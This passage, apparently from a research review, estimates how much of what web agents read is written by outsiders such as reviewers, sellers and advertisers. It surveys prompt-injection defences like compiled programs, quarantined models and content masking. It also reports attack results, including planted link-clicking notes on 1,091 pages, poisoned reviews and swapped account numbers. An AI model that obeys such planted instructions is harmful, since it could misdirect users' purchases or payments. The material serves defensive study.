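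If the two sets of outsiders don't overlap, adding the two element counts gives a crude combined share of about 25% of elements (22.7% plus roughly 2%). For outsiders to write half of the elements on a typical page, each of Villa and Tan's paths would have to stand for about 12 elements on the browsing pages, or 18 on the crawled ones. That is possible for long hotel listings with photos, prices and badges, but it seems unlikely as an average, because most of the paths ended in single elements or blocks of plain text. So on present evidence outsiders write a minority of the elements on an average page, though forums, review pages and marketplaces are likely exceptions.

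### From elements to words

A minority of elements can still contain a majority of the words. The two shares are related by a simple formula:

*s* = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the outsiders' share of the elements and *s* is their share of the words. The ratio *r* is the average number of words in an outsider's element divided by the average number in an element by the site's owner. If *r* is 1, *p* and *s* are equal.

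With *p* at 22.7%, outsiders write half of the words when *r* is about 3.4. On the invented headphones page, *r* was about 6.7. But Iqbal's third-party elements include so many scripts, pictures and buttons that their *r* could easily be below 1. If it were 0.5, third parties would write about 13% of the words.

Villa and Tan's outsiders are mostly people who write sentences, so a high ratio of words per outsider-written element to words per other element is more plausible for them. At a ratio of 6.7, a 2.3% share of elements becomes about 14% of the words. Reaching half would take a ratio of about 42. A long comment could reach that ratio against one-word menu entries, since comments on Spiegel Online averaged 69 words, but a whole site would have to resemble a forum to reach it.

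Nobody has yet measured *r* on a large sample, although the data to do it already exist. Iqbal's records include each element's direct text, which excludes the text of elements nested inside it, so adding up the words wouldn't count any twice. A researcher would remove code and styling, count the words in elements that came from a third party's frame or script, and divide by the page's total word count. Elements that a third party had only attached a listener to would count as the site's, which is possible because the records list changes to text separately from other changes. The records also include elements that a browser doesn't display, so the researcher could calculate *r* once for agents that read the page's code and once for agents that read screenshots.

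Iqbal has released 1,091 of the pages but left out any with more than 2,500 visible elements, which probably removes some of the longest comment threads.

Villa and Tan's labels would need a slightly different calculation. Since a path can end at a region, the researcher would count all the text below it, and count it only once where one flagged region sits inside another. The length placeholders of Nikolić and colleagues would make this easier because they already give the number of characters in each piece of text. Adding up the lengths inside the untrusted regions and dividing by the page's total would give the untrusted share of the text without anyone reading the reviews.

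The most useful measurement would apply both methods to the same pages. The recorder would first assign other companies' elements to those companies. A model would then pick out what customers and sellers had written from the elements still under the site's name. This would count each advert once and catch the reviews that Iqbal's method misses. The pages would have to include product pages and discussion threads, because a shop's landing page may not contain a full review.

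## The case that most tasks need little outsider text

An agent cancelling a subscription uses the site's own menus and buttons, and it would do just as well without the reviews and adverts along the way. On this view, the useful measure is how much outsider text a task requires, rather than how much is on the page, because a defence can hide what the agent doesn't need.

The *text read* is all the outsider text in the observations an agent receives while it works. The *text needed* is the outsider text it must have to finish the task correctly. Nearly all the evidence for this view is about the text needed.

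### Programs written before any page loads

An ordinary agent reads a page and then picks its next action. Piet and colleagues propose a design for web agents called compile-and-execute, in which a model writes a complete program from the user's request and a description of what the site can do, before any content from the site arrives. The program then calls the site's functions, such as a product search. The results can fill the program's variables or select an existing branch, but they can't add an action.

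Suppose a user asks an agent to add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to the basket. The program searches, drops everything over $200, sorts by rating and adds the top result without a language model reading anything. Summarizing the reviews would require a model to read them, so the design gives that job to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value in a predefined format. A poisoned review could distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent buy something. The design fails on requests such as "read my emails and complete all the action items", where the agent has to take instructions from text written by outsiders.

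To see how common each case is, Piet and colleagues classified the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that runs six kinds of working websites on researchers' own machines. Six annotators judged whether someone could write the program for a task ahead of time, knowing only the request and the site's functions, and whether that program would need a language model while it ran. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, and then all six reviewed the whole set and settled their disagreements through discussion. No two people labelled the same task independently, so there is no rate of agreement to check.

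| Site | Tasks | No model needed at run time | Model needed to interpret something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 192 | 154 (80%) | 38 (20%) |
| Shop's back office | 184 | 151 (82%) | 33 (18%) |
| Reddit-style forum | 129 | 106 (82%) | 23 (18%) |
| GitLab, where programmers keep code | 204 | 185 (91%) | 19 (9%) |
| Map | 128 | 101 (79%) | 27 (21%) |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 2 (9%) | 21 (91%) |
| All | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) |

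None of the 860 tasks resembled the email example.

The forum reaches 82%, even though the public writes nearly everything on it, because many things people do there, such as changing their own profile, don't depend on what anyone else wrote. Wikipedia is at the other extreme because the answers are in the prose. It has only 23 tasks, so it hardly affects the overall 81%, which would fall to about 70% if each site counted equally.

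The remaining 19% includes some map tasks that don't need outsider text, only a model's general knowledge, for example to work out that "Liberty Bell city" means Philadelphia. By contrast, one shop task asks for the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots, and it needs a model to read text written by sellers, who describe their products in different formats.

### Interfaces that mostly don't exist

The annotators assumed that every site offered a complete and trustworthy set of functions for programs to call. Few sites do, so Piet and colleagues call their result an upper bound. The forum software in WebArena comes with 16 such functions, which are enough for only 33% of the forum tasks. GitLab has hundreds, but they still don't cover everything its web pages offer.

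Somebody has to build the missing functions. If a model builds them by exploring the live site, it would read outsider text once, during setup, instead of during each task. A planted review could then corrupt a function that every later task relies on.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, implemented the design with hand-built interfaces. The team overlaps heavily with Piet's. Their agent, Baya, covers four of the six sites, leaving out the map and Wikipedia. A coding model writes each program and tests it against simulated replies, without accessing the live site. If the program fails, the model gets a restricted error message that contains no site content and may try again up to three times.

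In 616 of 627 runs (98.2%), no language model received any content from the site while the program ran. That is far more than the annotation would predict:

| Site | Tasks that annotators expected to need a model | Programs that used one | Tasks solved, across three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 20% | 4.1% | 62–74% |
| Shop's back office | 18% | 0.6% | 71–81% |
| Forum | 18% | 2.6% | 83–87% |
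| GitLab | 9% | 0% | 72–93% |

Part of the gap arises because 105 programs used ordinary code to score how similar two pieces of text were, which was often enough to find the right product or post. Other programs probably should have used a model but didn't. Chow and colleagues give the example of finding reviewers who think a product's ear cups are too small. A program that searches for the word "small" misses everyone who put it differently, so it reads less outsider text and gets a worse answer. The shop had the lowest success rates of the four sites, and it is also where reading reviews matters most.

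Even so, planning ahead did not make the agent less capable overall. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya solved 81.9% of the tasks, compared with 52.3% for an ordinary agent using the same model in a browser. Baya had the hand-built functions, which make many tasks easier, but an agent that had both the functions and a browser and chose its actions one at a time solved 59.0%. Baya was slower and more expensive, averaging 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, while the browser agent averaged 60 seconds and $0.16.

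A fixed program also breaks easily. If a user asks for the "COVID location tracker" project and the project's description lacks the word "tracker", the search returns nothing and the program may stop there. An ordinary agent would try a broader search instead. Piet and colleagues accept that ordinary agents are better for exploring, for sites that change often, and for tasks that span many sites. Finding the cheapest dishwasher from any shop fits at least two of those cases.

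### Hiding outsider text from an ordinary agent

Untrusted Content Masking, the defence by Nikolić and colleagues, lets the agent work step by step as usual, with no program written in advance, but replaces every outsider region with a labelled placeholder. When the agent needs something from a hidden region, it sends a question about that region to a quarantined model. It can ask about each region up to five times per task. The reply must be a yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list of at most ten options, so it can't contain an instruction to visit a malicious site.

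The defence was tested on ten websites built for the study: a bank, a calendar, a customer support desk, a shop, an email service, a forum, a job board, a wiki, and booking sites for restaurants and travel. Each had ten tasks, five that needed outsider text and five that did not. This even split was a design choice, so it can't be used to estimate how many tasks need outsider text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with the masking as without it on both groups of tasks. The typical task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much with the masking. About 15% of the tasks became cheaper. Nikolić and colleagues attribute this to less clutter, because an agent that can't scroll through long listings is more likely to use the site's filter.

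The tasks that needed outsider text often needed very little. One asked for the number of votes on a forum post about a memory leak, so the agent had to find the right post by its title. Another asked it to send $100 to a supermarket, using the account number from past transactions. An account number is short, but it is what a thief would want to change. Restricting the form of the reply doesn't prevent this, because a wrong account number can have the same format as the right one.

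Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, address this by checking each value before the agent can act on it. For example, a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that has not seen the post works out from trusted sources what the answer should be. The name passes only if it matches that answer, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't choose what passes it.

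Nikolić and colleagues also tested the masking on GitLab itself, after marking the outsider regions by hand. They used 41 task templates from WebArena, such as "How many commits did {user} make on {date}?". The agents declared four impossible because each required free-form text, such as a contributor's name or email address. So the other 37 templates, about 90%, needed at most short, structured answers from outsiders' text. When the quarantined model could return free-form text with the user's approval, the agents did as well as undefended ones.

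Chow and colleagues reran the defence on 154 GitLab tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It solved 75.3% of them, compared with 64.9% for a plain browser agent, but cost about $4.01 per task, some 25 times the browser agent's average. That ratio is far above 1.84, but the masked agent could also take 120 steps and the plain one only 30, which may account for some of the extra cost and some of the extra successes.

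### Knowing what to hide

Masking works only if someone has marked the outsider regions correctly, and few site owners will do that soon. In the test on Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab described earlier, a model working from page structure alone missed at most 8.5% of the element types on any of the three sites. Booking.com was difficult because most of the labels in its code are meaningless strings such as "ss133neaa". The model managed by using the page's layout and a few readable labels.

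The masking method did much worse when Seip and colleagues tested it with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, leaving 44.1% of outsiders' free text visible. Their own method left none. It starts with everything hidden and reveals only what its rules identify as the site operator's, so a mistake usually hides something useful instead of exposing something dangerous. The 44.1% is hard to compare with Nikolić and colleagues' 8.5%, because Seip and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system and counted pieces of free text instead of types of element. Still, the low miss rates may not carry over to other models and sites.

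Their definition of outsider content is also wider, covering anything that a party other than the operator can cause to change, including a post's timestamp and the number of open issues. But they reveal short values that match fixed patterns, such as prices, dates and ratings, because nobody can fit an instruction into them. Much of what a shopping task needs from sellers and reviewers has that form.

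In *Prismata*, by Villa, Tan and colleagues, a model that sees the user's request but nothing from the page chooses which kinds of author the task requires: members of the public, hosted businesses or embedded services. The defence then deletes content from the other kinds from the agent's view. If a purchase calls for reviews, the agent can read them but can't click on anything inside them. With no attack under way, the defence cut the share of tasks solved from 29.9% to 26.6%.

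That small loss supports the view only weakly, because the undefended agent failed about 70% of the tasks, and we can't tell from those failures whether the tasks needed outsider text. *Minim* (2026) applies a similar need-to-know rule to protect privacy. Before the agent sees a page, the method removes sensitive details that the task doesn't require.

### Steps on other companies' elements

All the tasks so far ran on test sites or on a single real application. Iqbal planned tasks on the landing pages of live websites. One model wrote five requests a user might make, based on each page's code, and another model planned one of them. The benchmark has 1,091 tasks, one per site. In 979 of them (90%), no step of the plan involved a third party's element.

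Of the other 112 tasks, 80 also needed nothing written by an outsider, since they involved only the cookie dialogs and second domains already mentioned. The remaining 32 tasks, or 2.9% of the total, used an embedded service such as a video player, a calendar or a translation widget.

We can learn little from these numbers about reviews or sellers' descriptions, because Iqbal's method counts whatever a site serves as the site's own content. The requests also came from landing pages, which seldom contain full reviews. And every request had to end in an action on the page, not a summary or an explanation, which excludes questions like "what do buyers say about the battery?", an obvious reason to send an agent to a product page.

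### From text needed to text read

Today's agents receive the whole page whatever the task, so they can still be exposed to a lot of outsider text when the task needs little of it. For comparison, Iqbal ran a conventional planner that gets a page's code in a single call. It took in a median of 16,571 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, and its plans averaged 1.6 steps.

Iqbal then planted one attack on each of the 1,091 pages, typically a note from a third party asking the agent to click some other link. The conventional planner followed the attack on 73.1% of the pages, even though about 90% of the tasks needed nothing from any third party. The model had been told to obey injected instructions, so 73.1% is not the rate for a normal agent, but it does show that having a simple task gives an agent little protection. A second planner, which saw one element at a time, let 12.8% of the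 attacks through, and for those the agent would have asked the user's permission before acting.

The programs in the 81% still handle outsider data. A program that sorts headphones by rating relies on reviewers for the ratings, and a seller who buys five-star reviews can push a product to the top. Piet and colleagues leave this out of scope because fake reviews fool people as well. Their design prevents a sentence in a review from changing what the program does. So the 81% is good evidence about injected instructions, but it doesn't show that outsiders can't influence what the agent buys.

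The amount of text an agent has to read also depends on whether it does the searching itself. Suppose eight reviews on the invented headphones page, of 40 words each, mention glasses. An agent asked whether the headphones suit people who wear glasses needs those 320 words, but something has to go through all 1,800 words of reviews to find them. If the agent does this, it reads at least 1,800 words. If a quarantined model does it and returns "yes", the agent reads none of the reviews, but it depends on a model that an attacker's review may have misled.

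Researchers chose WebArena's tasks and needed requests whose success a computer can check, which favours counting, finding and changing settings over matters of taste. Many tasks are also variations on a shared template. If the 41 GitLab templates cover all 204 GitLab tasks, each has about five versions, and the benchmark's 860 tasks contain far fewer than 860 distinct requests.

Chow and colleagues narrowed the set further by dropping 42 tasks they considered too vague or impossible to complete reliably, and all 31 that involved more than one site. People's requests are often vague, though. If someone asks for a "quiet" dishwasher under $600, the agent can filter by price, but it will probably have to look up how quiet each model is in sellers' descriptions or buyers' complaints.

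### Task logs that would settle the matter

The companies that run browsing agents could measure both quantities from their own records. They would need a random sample of real requests, so that common tasks count for more than rare ones, with a log of every observation the agent received, the actions it took and the final result. Someone would then label each passage by author, using a record of which script wrote it and a model's judgement about reviews and listings. Adding up the outsiders' words gives the amount of outsider text the agents read.

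To measure how much outsider text tasks need, researchers would have to replay each task on saved copies of the pages, removing one group's text at a time: first reviewers, then sellers, then advertisers and embedded services. If the agent reaches the same result without the reviews, the task didn't need them. A last replay with all outsider text removed would catch tasks that need a fact found in both a review and a seller's description. For purchases, the replay would have to stop before payment.

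The same agent can also give different results on the same page, which would make some text look necessary when it isn't. Iqbal reran the conventional planner twice on each of 20 pages where it had ignored the attack, and on 18 of them it followed the attack at least once. Each task would need several runs with nothing removed to show how often the result changes by chance.

Privacy is the obvious obstacle, since the logs would include people's purchases and messages. The company could run the replays itself and publish only summary statistics, such as the median number of outsider words read and the share of tasks that had the same result without them, broken down by type of request. The results for product research would be the most informative, because the benchmarks have the fewest realistic tasks there and sellers have the most to gain from planting a sentence.

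## Whether public crawls show what agents read

Until a company publishes such logs, most evidence on who writes web pages will come from public archives, usually Common Crawl. Khodayari and colleagues searched it for planted instructions, and Villa and Tan took half of their pages from it. Some researchers treat it as a picture of the whole web. For example, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) call a random sample of 10,000 of its pages a snapshot of the English-language internet.

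An agent's reading could differ from that snapshot because agents open other pages, or because they receive other text on the same pages.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a crawl about once a month. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks and holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, an average of about 65 pages each.

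Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, works from a database of known addresses. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, described the process in reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from earlier crawls, a small scouting crawl just before each main one, and sitemaps, in which sites list their own pages. The database drops an address if the crawler hasn't come across it for 13 months.

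Before each crawl, the software gives every address a score. It starts from a ranking of the page and adds a little for each day since the last fetch, with a larger bonus for pages it has never fetched. It subtracts a little for each day since it last saw the address, and a set amount if the page had vanished or hadn't changed. Then it takes addresses in order of score until it reaches a limit for the site. A separate limit controls how many of a site's addresses can enter the database at all, and this one depends on the site's *harmonic centrality*:

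*H*(*x*) = Σ 1/*d*(*y*, *x*)

The sum runs over every other site *y*, and *d*(*y*, *x*) is the number of links on the shortest route from *y* to *x*. A site that links directly to *x* adds 1, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no route adds nothing.

The number of people who visit a site doesn't directly affect how many of its pages Common Crawl includes. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, and its figures for December 2025 support this. Blogspot supplied 19.4 million pages, or 0.89% of the crawl, while Amazon.com supplied about 201,000, or 0.009%. Reddit, Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and LinkedIn were not among the 500 domains with the most pages, so each supplied fewer than 78,000 of the roughly 2.2 billion pages.

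Most of the crawl comes from small sites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to a site. In August 2026 the two lowest tiers had 99% of the domains and 70.5% of the pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Sites in these tiers include those of a German hair salon, a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Xavier estimates that about 3,000 domains receive half of all visits. An average over crawled pages therefore mostly describes sites that an agent will rarely open.

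The mix of sites in a crawl matters because popular and obscure sites often differ. Visokay and colleagues found AI-written or AI-edited text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest popularity tier and 11.6% in the highest. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) compared Common Crawl with Tranco, a ranking of popular domains, on several security weaknesses. It found that 18.5% of Common Crawl's domains and 9.7% of Tranco's were open to clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks visitors into clicking on a hidden page.

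On the other side, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that a sample of one billion tokens from Common Crawl resembled popular sites in language and subject, except that it had less adult content and more German. But sites on the same subject can have very different authors, as a car dealer's site and a car owners' forum do.

### Pages and text that the crawler misses

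Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, requests an address and stores the server's reply, along with a file of metadata and a plain-text version. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl listed the crawler's main restrictions in a reply to Nayak (2025), *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*: it never logs in, sends no cookies, and always obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone.

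The login rule excludes inboxes, baskets, order histories and personal feeds, all of which an agent using someone's logged-in browser can read. In the study by Lazer and colleagues, social media and email each took about a quarter of Americans' desktop browsing time, so the rule leaves out a large part of what people do online.

Common Crawl captures some paywalled articles and misses others. Some paywalls work only if the visitor's browser runs a script, and CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it stores the article. When the server withholds the text, the archive doesn't have it. *Infini-News* (2026) notes that Common Crawl's news archive lacks premium outlets' paywalled articles. The news archive's monthly volume also dropped noticeably from about mid-2023. Publishers blocking the crawler may explain part of the drop, though nobody has matched it to particular blocks.

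News publishers block crawlers that fetch pages for users less often than crawlers that gather training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% disallowed GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI. Fewer disallowed ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to users' requests. An agent can therefore open some news pages that are closed to training crawlers.

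Blocking explains few of the small sites missing from Common Crawl. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) sampled registered Slovak domains and found 7,787 with working sites, of which only 2,010 were on a list built from Common Crawl. Of the missing sites, 2.75% blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, compared with 0.35% of the listed ones. The other missing sites are probably absent because few sites link to them.

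Scripts make the biggest difference to what is stored from each page. On Iqbal's landing pages, about 63% of third-party elements sat inside frames or came from third-party scripts, and an archived copy would include none of these. Only 23 of the 2,008 pages in *WCXB*, a text-extraction benchmark (Foley, 2026), are blank until scripts run. More often, the archive keeps the article or product description and loses the adverts, review widget or comment thread.

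### Sorting the crawl by format

The best crawl-based count of page types comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*. They built a system called WebOrganizer, which gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as "news article" or "user review". A large model, Llama-3.1-405B, labelled about 80,000 pages from their text and address. Wettig and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate it, and this model labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. These are the formats that matter most here:

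| Format | Share of the corpus | Usual writers |
|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | The public |
| User reviews | 1.9% | The public |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | The public |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | The blog's owner |
| Product pages | 11.5% | A shop or a marketplace seller |
| News articles | 9.0% | Journalists |
| Content listings, such as catalogues and search results | 7.9% | The site, or the owners of the listed items |
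| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | Publishers, or volunteers on sites like Wikipedia |
| Spam and adverts | 2.2% | Advertisers and spammers |
| The other 15 formats | 32.0% | Mostly the site's owner |

The three formats written mainly by the public add up to 11.0%. The shares appear to be measured in tokens rather than pages, so the 11.0% is roughly a share of the text, and a long thread counts for more than a short one.

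Many product pages belong to shops that describe their own goods, so counting every product page as outsiders' work would be a mistake. Doing so would double the figure to 22.5%. Five large marketplaces (Made-in-China, Rakuten, eBay, Alibaba and Amazon) together supplied under 0.2% of Common Crawl's pages in December 2025, so the crawl is also a poor guide to marketplace listings.

The public's share, however, leaves out Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, because WebOrganizer files its articles under "knowledge articles" together with text from established publishers. Adding the whole format would raise the share to 14.6%, so adding Wikipedia alone would raise it to at most that.

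The small model also made mistakes. Wettig and colleagues tested it only on the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident about the format. The two models agreed on 91.8% of these pages, and on 80.5% in the category with the lowest agreement. The excluded pages probably include many that mix an article with a discussion.

### One label for a page with many authors

WebOrganizer instructs its model to pick the most prominent format when a page has more than one. A news article with a few comments is therefore labeled a news article, and the comments are left out of the public's total. If comments dominate the page, it is labeled a comment section, and the article is counted as the public's writing.

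The first error could be large. At Spiegel Online's rates, given earlier, 100 articles contain about 45,700 words by journalists and draw 149,000 words of comments from readers. If every page that WebOrganizer labelled a news article had lost comments on this scale, restoring them would add 29.4 units of text to the corpus's original 100 and raise the public's share from 11% to about 31%. That is surely too high for the web as a whole, because readers of few news sites comment as much as Spiegel's.

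Filtering also changes the share of a crawl written by the public. Before any labelling, Wettig and colleagues removed noisy and duplicate text, which cut the corpus by 88%, from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. They then tried two further filters that AI developers use to select training text. One keeps pages with educational value and would cut the three formats written by the public to 5.8% of the text. The other keeps text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations and would raise them to 16.2%. The initial cleaning could have moved the share as much, in either direction.

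### How a page becomes text

Before a model can label a page, a program has to extract the text from the page's code. These programs try to keep the main content and leave out clutter such as menus, adverts and cookie notices. Many of them recognise clutter by the names that developers give to parts of a page, and they often discard parts named "comment". This removes the readers' replies from a news page and nearly everything from a forum thread.

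Foley measured the damage on pages of seven types, each with a reference text that AI models drafted and a person reviewed. The score, F1, combines two fractions:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the tool's words that belong in the reference text, and *R* is the share of the reference text's words that the tool kept. A perfect extraction scores 1. The best-known tools did well on articles and much worse on forums and product pages.

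| Tool | Articles | Forums | Product pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura | 0.932 | 0.792 | 0.670 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.928 | 0.794 | 0.619 |
| Trafilatura | 0.924 | 0.575 | 0.562 |
| dom-smoothie | 0.903 | 0.520 | 0.489 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.880 | 0.589 | 0.464 |
| Resiliparse | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.608 |

Foley wrote rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these same pages, so its scores are slightly inflated. On forums, the tools that discard comments as clutter lost the thread's main content. Scores are also low on product pages, because many shops put the description in structured data that is meant for search engines and ignored by most tools.

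Wettig and colleagues used Resiliparse, one of the better tools for forums, so this step probably lowered their 8.3% figure for comment sections only a little. Another tool might have produced a much lower figure. If a tool kept only 60% of the words on forum and review pages and every word elsewhere, the public's share would drop from 11.0% to 6.9%. Some threads would also become so short that a length filter would remove them.

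ClueWeb22, a collection of 10 billion pages, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Common Crawl. Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues (2022) took its pages from a commercial search engine's index, favouring those most likely to satisfy someone who clicked on them in search results, and opened each one in a real browser with its scripts running. But their definition of a page's "primary content" excludes adverts and the comments under a blog post, so the clean text lacks much of what outsiders wrote. Someone could recount that text from the raw code, which is available for two billion pages.

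Extraction also affects agents directly. An agent that reads pages through a tool like Trafilatura misses many of the comments, which protects it from commenters but also prevents it from reporting what they think. An agent that gets the whole page also reads the menus and notices. On the invented headphones page, the platform's own text was 34% of the words, and most extraction tools would have removed a good part of it. The share of text that outsiders can write, if measured on extracted text, can therefore be too high for an agent that reads the whole page.

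### The same pages, visited by an agent and by a crawler

*Beyond the Landing Page* (November 2026) compared the visits of two agents with those of a crawler on 2,000 popular sites. Both agents ran the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, with instructions to visit ten pages per site and dismiss anything that blocked the view. An ordinary crawler using the Chromium browser then loaded the same addresses. Software recorded the *tracking companies* on each page, meaning the owners of outside domains that DuckDuckGo's list classifies as advertising, analytics, session recording or social tracking.

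As noted earlier, the agent that reads a page's code recorded 6.00 tracking companies per page, against the crawler's 4.01. The agent that works from screenshots recorded 7.24, against the crawler's 4.29, on 3,759 matched pages.

Cookie dialogs explain much of the difference. Pages with a consent manager accounted for 28% of the matched pages and 62% to 65% of the additional companies. In a separate crawl of 445 sites, the agent explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once. In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, pages loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, most of them in advertising, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page.

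So an agent that accepts dialogs to get past them activates much of a page's advertising technology, which a passive crawler doesn't. The agent's pages probably contain more adverts as a result. The size of the increase is unknown because the researchers counted companies, not adverts. Several companies may bid for, deliver and measure a single advert, and an analytics company may display none.

If third-party elements rose in proportion to the number of companies, Iqbal's average of 22.7% of elements would become about 31%. This is a rough upper figure, and it is still well below half.

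Timing also affects what reaches the model. The agents stayed on a page for about 20 to 24 seconds and the crawler for 7 or 8. In a comparison with 26 human volunteers on the same pages, the code-reading agent recorded 1.71 times as many companies. Cutting off its recordings at the length of each person's visit lowered the ratio to 0.95, so much of the extra activity came late in its visits. An advert that loads after the harness has captured the page reaches the model only if the agent observes the page again.

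The study also gives a reason to distrust crawls that go deeper than home pages. Sites refused the ordinary crawler on 0.2% of landing pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages, while they refused the agents no more often on those later pages, where most reviews and threads are. The study's crawler ran scripts, but Common Crawl's doesn't, so Common Crawl's archive differs from what an agent sees by more than the gap between 4.01 and 6.00.

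The agents used one small model and browsed from the United States, where cookie dialogs are less common than in Europe. A stronger model, or one that refuses cookies by default, might load content from fewer companies.

### Which way each bias pushes

The 11.0% is the only crawl-based figure for public writing that comes from a large sample, so it matters how each weakness skews it as an estimate for agents.

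| Feature of the measurement | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No logins, little social media | Too low | Other people write nearly all of a feed or inbox |
| Mostly small sites | Probably too low | A roofing contractor's site rarely has a discussion |
| Scripts don't run | Too low | Review widgets and late comment threads are missing |
| One label per page | Probably too low | Comments under an article count as the article |
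| Tools drop comments | Too low | Short or empty threads weigh less |
| Tools drop menus and notices | Too high | Agents often receive these as well |
| Quality filtering | Unclear | Two common filters move the share in opposite directions |
| Forum pages count whatever the task | Too high for chores | An agent paying a bill opens no threads |

Most of the large effects suggest that public crawls understate how much outsider-written text agents read. Villa and Tan's counts fit this, with about 9 outsider elements per crawled page and 23 per page from recorded browsing tasks. For an agent doing research on the open web, 11% is probably nearer to the bottom of the plausible range for public writing than to the middle. It may be too high for an agent that mostly fills in forms. Advertisers' text would add to the 11%, which covers only the three formats that the public mainly writes.

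### A crawl that would answer the question

A useful crawl would start from the pages agents choose to visit. Researchers could give several agents a realistic mix of tasks and save every observation exactly as the model received it. They would also save the page's code after its scripts had run, the contents of its frames and a screenshot. They would make each visit twice, once accepting cookies and once refusing them, and use test accounts for sites that need a login.

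Researchers would need to label individual passages rather than whole pages. Iqbal's recorder and a labelling model, combined as described earlier, could assign each passage to the site, a seller, a member of the public or an embedded company. The researchers would count the words in the observation, then count them again after each common extraction tool had processed the page. Comparing the counts would show how much of an older estimate was due to the tool.

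The sample wouldn't have to be enormous, but it should cover many sites. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, found that 43% to 62% of the variation in pages' quality scores lies between sites, with the rest between pages of the same site. If authorship behaves similarly, extra pages from one site add little information. The effective number of independent pages is

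*n* = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the number of sites, *m* the pages taken from each, and *ρ* the share of variation between sites. Take *ρ* as 0.5 and a budget of 20,000 pages. Ten pages from each of 2,000 sites are worth about 3,600 independent pages, while three pages from each of about 6,700 sites are worth 10,000. If outsiders' share of the text varied from page to page with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the larger number would fix the overall average to within about 0.6 of a point. Separate estimates for each kind of task would be less precise.

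Researchers could also use a sample like that to correct estimates from the big archives. For pages that appear in both, they could compare the amount of outsiders' text in the agent's observation with the amount in Common Crawl's copy. The ratio, calculated separately for forums, shops, news sites and other types of site, would then be applied to the billions of pages that no agent visited. Visokay and colleagues similarly use labelled texts to correct for the mistakes of AI detectors. They also include all of the most central domains and a random sample of the others, then weight the results to represent the full population. A crawl meant to show what agents read could use the same design but weight by visits instead of by number of pages.

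Some obstacles would remain. Displaying one page takes more than 50 further requests on average, according to Overwijk and colleagues, which is practical for 20,000 pages but not for two billion. A crawler that behaves like an agent must also ignore some robots.txt files, as the crawl for *Beyond the Landing Page* did, and marketplaces may object to automated accounts. Private pages are the hardest to study because a test inbox contains only what the researchers put in it. Volunteers could instead install software that counts each author's words on the volunteer's own computer and sends back only the totals.

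## Who writes the search results and sources behind AI answers

An agent with an open question, such as which dishwasher under $600 is quietest, usually starts with a search, and the results largely determine whose pages it reads. A public crawl can't reproduce that selection. Researchers seldom see everything an AI system read to produce an answer, but anyone can collect the links it cites, so most of the evidence comes from counting citations.

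### From a question to a citation

Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, work much like a research agent. The model first decides whether to search. If it does, it rewrites the question as several queries and sends them to a search tool, which returns a list of addresses, usually with titles and sometimes with a *snippet*, a short extract from the page. The model opens some of the pages, writes its answer and links to some of its sources.

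A survey of research on getting pages into AI answers, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), breaks the chance of a citation into steps like these. Written out in full, the chance that an answer cites a given page is

*P*(cited) = *P*(search) × *P*(returned | search) × *P*(cited | returned)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first factor can be well below 1. The survey mentions a test in which ChatGPT did no web search in 57.8% of repeated runs. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined logs of about 14,000 answers from spring 2025 and found no page visits behind 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of those from OpenAI's models. A model that answers from memory reads no outsider text at all.

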